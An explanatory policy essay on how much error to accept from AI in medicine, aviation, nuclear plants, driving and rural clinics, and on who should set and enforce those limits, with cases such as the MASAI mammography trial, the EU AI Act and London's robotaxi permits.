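In the MASAI trial, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms between April 2021 and December 2022. Two radiologists read each scan in the control group. In the other group, software first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious spots on the higher-scoring scans.

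In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the limits they set in advance. After 80,000 women had enrolled, they checked that screening with AI was finding more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The main test concerned interval cancers, which are missed by screening and found before the next round or within two years. The researchers would accept at most 20% more of these with AI, a margin they chose by weighing missed cancers against the reading work saved. At the control group's rate, 20% is about 3.5 extra interval cancers per 10,000 women.

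*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the interval cancers.

| | Two radiologists | AI with one or two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
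| Scan readings | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 74% | 81% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with almost no change in false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the true difference could be anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The result therefore fell narrowly within the trial's limit but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The press release reproduced in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) overstates the result by presenting the 12% reduction as a finding.

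Oddly, screening with AI found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other additional cancers may be ones that the next round would have found anyway, in which case the women gained earlier treatment. Some may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm. The next rounds of screening should help distinguish these two groups.

Radiologists working without AI missed about a quarter of the cancers, so a screening programme has good reason to try something new. But its errors come to light slowly. The last women joined the trial in December 2022, and the researchers published the interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds, in January 2026. A programme that installed a faulty update might notice within months that it was finding fewer cancers, but it would need years to count the ones it had missed.

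Gommers said the results do not support replacing health professionals with AI, because at least one radiologist still read every scan. The trial also used one AI system and one type of scanner, and its radiologists were fairly experienced.

### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but doctors can usually prevent this if they find the damage early. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested software that looks for the damage in photographs taken by ordinary clinic staff. The clinic gets a result on the spot, and no eye doctor looks at the photographs. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software.

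The researchers discussed minimum results with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and froze the software before the trial began. The software had to detect at least 85% of patients with more than mild damage and clear at least 82.5% of the others. It detected 87.2% and cleared 90.7%. The FDA authorised it in April 2018, the first time the agency had allowed an AI in any field of medicine to diagnose without a clinician reading the result.

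The first figure passed by a small margin. The software missed 25 of the 198 patients with the disease, and the true detection rate could be from 82% to 91%. A regulator who required the bottom of that range to exceed 85% would have rejected the software. An almost identical version had detected 97% in a laboratory study, so the share of patients missed was about four times as high in real clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues think this was partly because clinic staff took poorer photographs and the trial compared the software's results with more detailed images.

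Missing 13% of patients is easier to accept in screening for diabetic eye disease than in many other settings. The damage usually develops over years, and a patient with a negative result should be tested again a year later. The software also detected all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease. The present system works badly. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations, and in three earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, eye doctors detected on average only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases.

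Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, half of them see an eye doctor, and the doctors detect 73% of the cases they see. The doctors would find 73 people with the disease. Software that detects 87% of cases would find 174 if the clinic used it to test everyone, and it would find as many as the doctors even if it detected only 37%.

The FDA still had good reasons to want more than 37%. Patients may stop seeing an eye doctor once the software has cleared them, and a doctor would also look for other diseases. In the trial, the software did not flag six patients with a sign of possible glaucoma, a disease it was not designed to detect. The researchers estimated that about two of the six had it.

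*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the software's manufacturer accepts liability by contract in place of the clinicians, so patients have someone to hold responsible if the software fails them. The paper calls this arrangement exceptional.

### Rules for medical AI that acts alone

In the United States, AI may act without a clinician, but such a product will usually need the FDA's permission for a specific use. Congress exempted some software from medical-device law in 2016, but the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). According to the National Law Review, FDA guidance from January 2026 means the agency is also likely to regulate software that gives time-critical orders or does not show its reasoning.

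An FDA discussion paper from August 2026 suggests judging the risk of medical devices that use generative AI by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. It changes no rules. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives two of the FDA paper's examples. Software that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat ranks below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, although both act alone. A doctor can usually stop the wrong antibiotic the next day, but if the stroke is caused by bleeding, a clot-dissolving drug can kill the patient within hours.

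Patients are less able than clinicians to recognise a wrong answer, so software they use directly may need tighter controls (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices approved, strongly favours this because a study before launch tests only one fixed version of a device on one group of people. The exchange makes sense for errors that show up within days, such as a bad reaction to a drug, but much less sense for cancer screening, where a monitoring team would wait years for the most important result.

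Vara's European certificate covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms, The Next Web reports. The restriction is sensible because the same miss rate leaves more cancers undetected where cancer is more common. Suppose the software misses 4% of cancers. If 7 in every 1,000 screened women have cancer, it would miss about 3 cancers per 10,000 women. In a clinic for women with lumps, where perhaps 1 in 20 has cancer, it would miss 20 per 10,000.

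### One pilot at the controls

On long flights, airlines carry three or four pilots so that two can stay at the controls while the others rest. Manufacturers have proposed a crew of two, with one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other sleeps. In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded from a study it had commissioned that nobody could yet show that leaving one pilot at the controls in today's cockpits is as safe as keeping two pilots there.

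The study found too little evidence that airlines could control several dangers of flying with one pilot at the controls, though it did not find that doing so would cause crashes. The cockpit would have to detect that the pilot had fallen ill or asleep. The resting pilot would have to wake up, shake off grogginess and understand the situation quickly. Something would have to replace the second pilot's checks on the first, and someone would have to fly when the first needed the toilet.

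In February 2024 a Lufthansa co-pilot lost consciousness while the captain was in the toilet. Spanish investigators found that the aircraft, with 205 people on board, flew for about ten minutes with nobody in control. The autopilot kept it stable until the co-pilot recovered enough to open the locked cockpit door. The incident shows that an airliner can fly for a while with no pilot in control if nothing else goes wrong.

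An aircraft in cruise has no safe state comparable to a parked car, because it has to keep flying until somebody lands it. When the autopilot switched off on the Air France flight that crashed in 2009, the captain was resting. He reached the cockpit about a minute and a half later, but he and the two co-pilots did not work out what was wrong, and the aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes after he arrived.

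Aviation doctors have long used a rule of thumb that accepts up to a 1% chance per year of sudden incapacitation for a pilot in a two-person crew, or about one in a million per hour. If a regulator applied aviation's limit of one catastrophe per billion hours to this danger, the system for detecting the problem and getting the other pilot to the controls in time could fail in only about 1 in 1,000 emergencies. As a rough estimate using the rule of three, showing this would take about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure.

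EASA can wait for that evidence because flying with two pilots is already extremely safe. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights in 2024. Passengers would also bear most of the risk of smaller crews for savings that would go mostly to airlines.

EASA also classifies AI by how much authority people keep:

| Level | What the AI does | What people can do |
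|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives information or suggests an action | Make every decision |
| 2 | Carries out tasks or shares decisions with the crew | Direct it, or supervise and override it |
| 3 | Decides and acts largely alone | Step in when it alerts them, or in the most advanced form not at all |

The detailed guidance EASA proposed in November 2025 covered only the first two levels. American regulators also treat aircraft more cautiously than cars. The National Academies committee notes that aviation officials generally get involved early in the development of a safety system, while road-safety officials more often get involved near the end.

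### Handing over control in a nuclear plant

When AI runs a reactor and a person stands ready to take over, the handover can itself cause an accident. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2010 incident at Arkansas Nuclear One, an American plant. Operators did not properly complete a switch from automatic to manual control of a control rod, and the reactor's power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds. The automation was conventional, but even a perfectly reliable AI would not remove the danger of a faulty handover.

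Mascherona and colleagues describe five levels of automation, from manual control to full autonomy. Handover matters at the third, where the person and machine share control, and at the fourth, where the machine is in control and a person supervises. They then list ways in which a handover could go wrong:

- The machine does not recognise that it needs help, or asks too late.
- The operator takes over without understanding the state of the reactor.
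- The operator takes over when only the machine can act precisely enough.
- The machine stops watching for faults before the operator has finished taking over.

 

More automation can make a plant more dangerous before it makes it safer, because moving from decision support to shared control adds a new handover of control. Mascherona and colleagues would accept the move only if the operator finds the likely causes of a bad handover, applies established good practice, adds safety margins and, where necessary, checks the result against numerical risk limits. Their list shows what could go wrong but not how often, so a regulator would still need trials with real operators.

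### Using an AI that nobody has proved safe

In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue that a plant with an independent safeguard, such as a reactor's shutdown system, can use AI safely without proving that the AI itself is safe. If an AI used to make the reactor more efficient makes a bad adjustment, the plant loses some production but does not have an accident.

They would also keep the old control software and add a monitor of the plant's state. If the AI pushes the plant towards its limits, the monitor returns control to the old software. This avoids a hurried handover to a person. The AI can also keep learning, because the safety argument does not depend on how the AI works. But engineers must show that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the shutdown system.

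An unreliable AI can become a safety problem even when the shutdown system works exactly as before, because it can trigger that system more often. Suppose the shutdown system fails once in every 10,000 times it is triggered. If the old software triggers it once a year, engineers can expect a failed shutdown about once in 10,000 years, but if an AI triggers it every week, they can expect one about every 190 years.

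The argument also depends on the system having a safe state. A reactor has one only while its cooling works. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, then overheated when the tsunami knocked out their cooling. An airliner over the ocean has no safe state, so the argument gives much less support to replacing a pilot.

### The settings side by side

| Setting | Worst failure | Can people undo it? | Time to step in | Safe state | People's performance now | Who benefits | When errors show |
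|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Late cancers, possibly at many sites | Sometimes | Months | A radiologist reads the scan | Good, but misses about a quarter of cancers | Patients and clinics | Up to two years later |
| Diabetic eye test | Lost sight | Often, if found early | Months | Referral to an eye doctor | Many patients get no examination | Mainly patients now left out | A year or more later |
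| One pilot in cruise | Hundreds of deaths | No | Seconds to minutes | None until landing | Excellent | Mainly airlines | Often only in an emergency |
| Nuclear plant | Radiation over a wide area | No | Seconds to hours | Shutdown with cooling | Very good | Operators and power users | Rare faults may stay hidden for years |
| Driving | Deaths, possibly across a fleet | No | Often a second or two | Stopping somewhere safe | Mixed | Passengers, and others if crashes fall | Crashes show at once |
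| Weapons | Mass civilian deaths or a wider war | No | Seconds to hours | Holding fire, unless under attack | Uneven | The side using them | Sometimes never |

The acceptable error rate depends mostly on how severe the harm could be, how well people do the task now, and how the benefits are divided. How much uncertainty a regulator can accept at the start depends on whether errors can be reversed and how quickly they show. Whether human control would help depends on how much time a person has to intervene and whether the system has a safe state to fall back on.

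People can agree on every entry in the table and still weigh the entries differently, so the table does not produce a number. For example, someone who objects in principle to machines choosing whom to kill will not change their mind because a weapon scores well on the other features.

### When there is no doctor

A hypothetical rural clinic has a health worker but no doctor, and is a day's journey from the nearest hospital. A company offers it software that decides which sick children need hospital care. The software detects 85% of serious cases, which would be too few for a city hospital with good paediatricians. The obvious argument for using it in the clinic is that 85% is better than nothing.

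But even without the software, parents make their own judgements. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sick children need hospital care, and the parents of 20 of them take them there. The software would flag about 42 of the 50. If every family followed its advice, 42 would reach hospital. If only half of the flagged families could afford the journey, and the parents of the other eight stayed at home because the software had reassured them, only 21 would, one more than without the software.

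The software helps only if

detection rate × share of flagged families who reach care > share who reach care without it

If the software detects 85% of the children who need care, and 40% already reach care without it, at least 47% of the families it correctly flags must make the journey to match that 40%. Paying for a bus might save more children than improving the software. If the software also wrongly flags 10% of the 950 children who don't need care, it will advise 95 families to make an unnecessary journey.

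The lack of a doctor justifies accepting less accurate software, but the evidence that it helps should be just as strong. No doctor will notice the software's mistakes, and a child who dies at home may never appear in its records. The company should compare outcomes for children in similar places with and without the software, and the clinic should follow up some of the children the software clears.

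The acceptable level also depends on the kind of decision. World Health Organization recommendations from 2021 allow health services to use software in place of human readers to screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis in people aged 15 or over. Anyone the software flags still needs further tests, so a false alarm need not lead to months of unnecessary treatment. A clinic that screens this way but has no brain scanner should not let software give clot-dissolving drugs for strokes, because the clinic cannot rule out a bleed in the brain and nobody there could treat the consequences.

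Families could also fairly ask why they should accept software that the capital would reject. The difference is justified if the capital has doctors who do better than the software, but not if the company just finds it cheaper to test its product on people with no alternative. The first reason holds only while the clinic has no such doctor. If a doctor who detects 95% of serious cases starts work there, the government should no longer let software that detects 85% clear children on its own. The government should review the permission whenever local care improves, and it should not treat the software as a reason to stop recruiting doctors.

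## Who should set the limits

In the rural clinic, someone has to decide whether software that detects 85% of seriously ill children is good enough. Someone also has to check that it does detect 85%, and someone has to answer to the parents of a child it wrongly keeps at home, though one body need not do all three.

How much risk is acceptable is a value judgement, so the people who make it need some right to speak for those who will bear the risk. Those who check a system against the limit need expertise and independence. Those who answer for harm need money and some connection to the decisions that led to it. These tasks overlap a little, because a tester who counts every borderline error as harmless relaxes the limit without saying so.

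### Developers

A developer knows its system better than anyone else and can change it fastest, but also earns money by releasing it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts who was responsible for dealing with 24 risks from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts typically rated the responsibility of general-purpose model developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies at 4 or 5. They rated the public's responsibility at 2 or 3, but its vulnerability at 4 or 5.

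The experts were judging who is responsible for a risk, not whether developers and regulators should set the limits. "Responsible" meant having the duty and ability to reduce a risk, and a part in causing it. A factory can be responsible for cleaning its smoke without having the right to decide how much of it the neighbours should breathe. The panel also consisted of AI experts, so its answers are weak evidence of what other people exposed to the risks would say.

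Saeri and colleagues doubt that voluntary action by developers is enough. A company that delays a model to make it safer pays for the delay and may lose customers to a rival, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

Some of the usual ways to set limits also suit companies better than the public. Ziosi and colleagues describe one called risk-bearing capacity, which measures how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. This measure can miss harm to the public, since a well-insured company might easily survive an accident that killed ten bystanders.

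Developers should not decide how much danger other people must accept, but they should be free to set stricter limits than the law does, as Anthropic tried to do with the Pentagon.

### Hospitals and professions

A hospital knows its scanners, its patients and how busy its radiologists are. It can also measure how many of the software's errors those radiologists catch, which the developer can't do remotely. But a large teaching hospital may have statisticians to do this work, and a small clinic may have only the seller's marketing material. If each sets its own limit, patients' safety will depend on where they live.

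Professional bodies can reduce these differences by agreeing on common standards. They may also notice problems that AI specialists miss, which is one reason Utah should have consulted its medical board before letting software renew prescriptions. However, a profession may be protecting its members' jobs as well as its patients, so it should not set the limits alone.

### Regulators and standards bodies

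A regulator has legal authority, can compare several companies' data and can order a dangerous product off the market. But it is often slow and short of experts, and the developer then tends to end up assessing its own product. The American aviation regulator, for example, let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX.

Regulators also have a reason to be too cautious. An official who approves a dangerous system may lose her job, but nobody can name the patients who would have lived if she had approved a good one sooner.

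Standards bodies bring together engineers, companies and other interested groups to write detailed technical rules. They are well placed to specify how to test an emergency brake, but they have no democratic mandate to decide how many deaths a city should tolerate.

### Courts and insurers

Courts and insurers can make a developer pay for the harm it causes, even if no regulator foresaw the danger. From 9 December 2026, a new European directive on defective products covers software, including AI. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges will therefore help decide what is acceptable as they rule on individual injury cases.

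Insurers can act before anyone sues by charging more for dangerous systems. Suppose each death costs an insurer £2 million. A fleet that causes one death per 100 million miles then costs the insurer 2p a mile, and a fleet that causes five costs it 10p. Charging the second operator more gives it a good reason to improve its cars.

The threat of being sued works badly as a deterrent to disasters that cost more than the company can pay. Suppose a company worth £1 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing £100 billion of harm. The expected harm is £100 million a year, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is £1 million. It therefore has about 1% of the incentive it should have to prevent the harm. Compulsory insurance would help, but few insurers would cover the full £100 billion.

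### Asking the public

A legislature has the best claim to speak for people who never chose a risk and can't avoid it. But legislators seldom write numerical limits into law. The British Parliament, for example, left ministers to work out what "careful and competent" driving meant for a self-driving car.

Polls give legislators little help in setting a numerical limit. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities in both parties, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. This suggests that people want more caution from someone, but a person who answers "too fast" out of fear for their job might still be happy to ride in a driverless car.

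People also find very small probabilities hard to judge. James Hammitt and John Graham found in 1999 that the amount people say they would pay for a lower risk of death usually rises much less than in proportion to the reduction in risk. Someone who would pay £50 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk might pay only £80 to avoid one ten times as large. A regulator who took both answers literally would get two very different values for a life.

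Citizens' juries, in which a small group of people hear from experts and discuss a question for several days, can do better. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), Sabine van der Veer and colleagues described two British juries, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors chose among AI systems, knowing that the more accurate ones were worse at explaining their decisions. They preferred accuracy for medical uses such as diagnosing strokes, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice.

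The jurors showed that ordinary people can weigh one good against another and give different answers for different settings. However, they did not set a maximum error rate, and 36 people cannot represent a country.

A jury could get closer to a limit by comparing outcomes instead of probabilities. For example, it might choose between a screening programme that misses 120 cancers and gives results within a week, and one that misses 50 but takes a month. Several such choices would give officials a range from which to draft a limit. They could then publish the draft with their reasons and invite objections, as British nuclear regulators did in 1988.

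### Who does each task now

| | Decides what risk is acceptable | Judges whether a system meets the limit | Answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in the European Union | Mostly the developer | The developer for most uses, an outside body for many medical devices | Developers and users, under product and national law |
| AI in the United States | The organisation, unless its sector has a limit | The organisation, or a regulator such as the FDA | Whoever the courts find liable |
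| Driverless taxis in London's pilot | National government, though the city can refuse a service | A national vehicle agency | The vehicle's insurer, at first |

### Europe's undefined word

The AI Act requires the residual risk from each hazard and from the whole system to be "acceptable", but it doesn't define the word. The European Commission's *Article 9* does not specify who should judge this or by what measure. Developers must first design out risks as far as technically feasible, control the ones they can't remove, and inform the people who will use the system. A company could do all of this and still not know whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

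*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the original proposal unworkable and recommended adding a test of reasonableness, a comparison of costs and benefits, and guidance from regulators. The final law narrowed "any" residual risk to "relevant" residual risk, but Article 9(5) still has no test of reasonableness.

The Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to supply the detail. Their draft standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), tells developers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but gives no acceptable levels of risk. It describes how to choose these criteria for each remaining risk and for all remaining risks together.

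A single numerical limit would make no sense for a standard that covers both recruitment software and power grid controls. But without any numerical limits, two companies selling similar water pump controls could choose very different ones. One might accept a dangerous failure every 10,000 hours and the other every million hours. The draft's instruction to consider the state of the art should narrow the gap but may not close it.

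A system that follows an officially recognised standard will be presumed to meet the Act's requirements that the standard covers. For most high-risk uses outside products that already need approval, the developer checks its own compliance. The developer can therefore choose the limit and decide that its system has met it, although the authorities may later challenge that decision.

The European trade union confederation has helped to develop the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, so companies are not the only ones involved. The standard is not finished, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that Germany was still collecting public comments in November. Partly because the standards were late, the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated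 products.

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, of the University of Oxford, criticised this approach before the draft appeared. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), they argue that the EU treats AI as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable, although people may distrust a system that experts have approved, or trust one that doesn't deserve it. In *Three pathways for standardisation* (2024), they describe what standards bodies could do with moral questions:

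- They could answer the questions themselves, which would put technical committees in charge of decisions that belong to the public.
- They could look for an existing consensus, which may be mistaken or missing, and so leave developers or users to decide.
- They could make developers test their systems and publish the results, so that people closer to the risk can decide.

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt prefer the last option. The 2026 draft looks more like the option before that, because it leaves the level of risk to the developer. Publishing test results would help a screening programme, which can compare products and refuse them all. It would help a pedestrian much less. She can read that a car's brakes fail once in 10,000 emergencies, but she can't choose which cars drive past her, so someone else has to enforce a limit to protect her.

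### The American framework

In 2023 the US government's standards agency, NIST, published a voluntary framework for AI risk that leaves organisations and their sectors to decide how much risk is acceptable. Under the framework, organisations should follow their sector's existing limits and set reasonable ones where none exist. They should also stop developing or using a system that presents an unacceptable risk, such as a catastrophic one, until they can manage the risk.

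This approach works best where a strong regulator already exists. A company that makes software to diagnose eye disease must satisfy the FDA, however much risk it would have accepted on its own. The approach is weaker for general-purpose models, which don't belong to a single sector. Their developers are left to decide what "catastrophic" means and how small a chance of it they will accept.

### London's robotaxis

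Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, licenses ordinary taxis and private-hire cars. In May 2026 Britain opened a separate permit scheme for driverless services, which gives most of the power to national bodies. The government's guidance, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), divides the work as follows:

- The Vehicle Certification Agency judges whether the car can drive itself safely and legally.
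- The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) decides on the permit for the transport secretary, and can later change, suspend or withdraw it.
- TfL gives or refuses its consent.
- The insurer is liable if the car causes an accident while driving itself.

Under section 85 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government cannot grant a permit for a taxi-like service in London without the consent of Transport for London (TfL). This gives TfL a veto, but a clumsy one. TfL has six weeks to answer yes or no, and if it misses the deadline or refuses without written reasons, the law treats it as having agreed.

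Suppose a company applies to run 500 cars, and TfL would be happy to try 100. TfL can ask the company to change its plans before the formal request arrives, but after that it must accept all 500 or none. If the cars then block junctions, only the DVSA can suspend the permit. TfL's strategy director, Christine Calderato, has said that "we have no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street" (Wright, 2026, *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*). An authority in that position may refuse a service it would have accepted as a small trial.

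The national government defends the arrangement in a letter to the London Assembly, the city's elected scrutiny body. In *Automated passenger services permitting in London*, Connick (2026) argues that national permits bring expertise and keep safety standards the same everywhere, while cities can still consider local effects. He wrote in June that the government had no plans to change TfL's role. The government also has its own reasons to want the cars on the road, because it hopes the scheme will attract investment and create jobs (*Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, 2026).

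The London Assembly Transport Committee wants Transport for London (TfL) to issue robotaxi permits. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the committee doubts that safety results from American cities will carry over to London's complicated streets, and worries about congestion, wheelchair access and how the cars would deal with ambulances. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reports that the committee wants TfL to be able to withdraw permits and limit the number of cars once the full rules take effect in 2027. The mayor, Sadiq Khan, is also asking for more powers and has raised the possibility of a cap.

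The committee commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,053 Londoners, in which 42% opposed driverless passenger cars and 29% supported them. This opposition gives the city a reason to be cautious, but the survey does not show how safe the cars would have to be to change opponents' minds.

A national agency should set the minimum level of safety and test the cars against it, because a car's ability to recognise a cyclist does not change at a city boundary and crash data are too scarce to divide among many local regulators. The agency should use evidence from London's streets as well as from Phoenix. Congestion and the number of cars a district can absorb do vary from city to city, so TfL should be able to attach conditions on those matters and suspend a service that breaks them.

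A city may misuse these powers to protect existing taxi drivers from competition. Khan has openly mentioned drivers' livelihoods, which are a legitimate concern for a mayor but not a safety argument. The duty to give written reasons makes it harder for a city to present that concern as a matter of safety.

The veto is untested so far. Wright reports that by mid-October none of the three companies hoping to run driverless services had formally applied for a permit. Anonymous sources blamed the delay on TfL's missing guidelines, but *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026) found that the limits of the technology also contributed.

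In September, Uber and the British company Wayve launched a robotaxi service with 12 cars under ordinary private-hire licences. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that these licences require a driver, who remains legally responsible even while the software is driving. Under a driverless permit, the insurer would be liable for a crash that the software caused. The choice of licence therefore determines who is responsible for the software's mistakes, and the current one leaves much of that responsibility with the driver.

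### Risks that cross borders

A city can keep a taxi off its streets, but a country cannot easily keep out a computer virus or a disease that someone made with another country's AI model. The country that hosts the developer may also accept too much risk. Suppose that releasing a model would bring the host country $10 billion in benefits and cause an expected $100 billion of harm, spread evenly over the world's population. A host with 5% of that population would bear $5 billion of the harm and still gain $5 billion overall, while the rest of the world would bear the other $95 billion.

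In November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. So did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate".

The alerts could be useful, because a developer that learns of another company's accident can check its own models for the same fault. But the Paris Call contains no common limit on risk and no deadlines. If the signatories can decide when outside testing is appropriate, a company can avoid it when it matters most. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, two of the largest developers.

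Aviation has a stronger system. Under a 1944 treaty, countries agree on minimum safety standards and certify their own aircraft, and they must recognise each other's certificates only if those certificates meet the minimum. If a country's inspectors are lax, other countries may bar its airlines from landing, which gives it a reason to improve its inspections. Governments could similarly refuse to let companies sell AI models that no competent regulator has checked. This would put pressure on companies that want customers abroad, but it would not stop people from downloading models that developers give away. Governments would have to agree on a limit for those models before their release.
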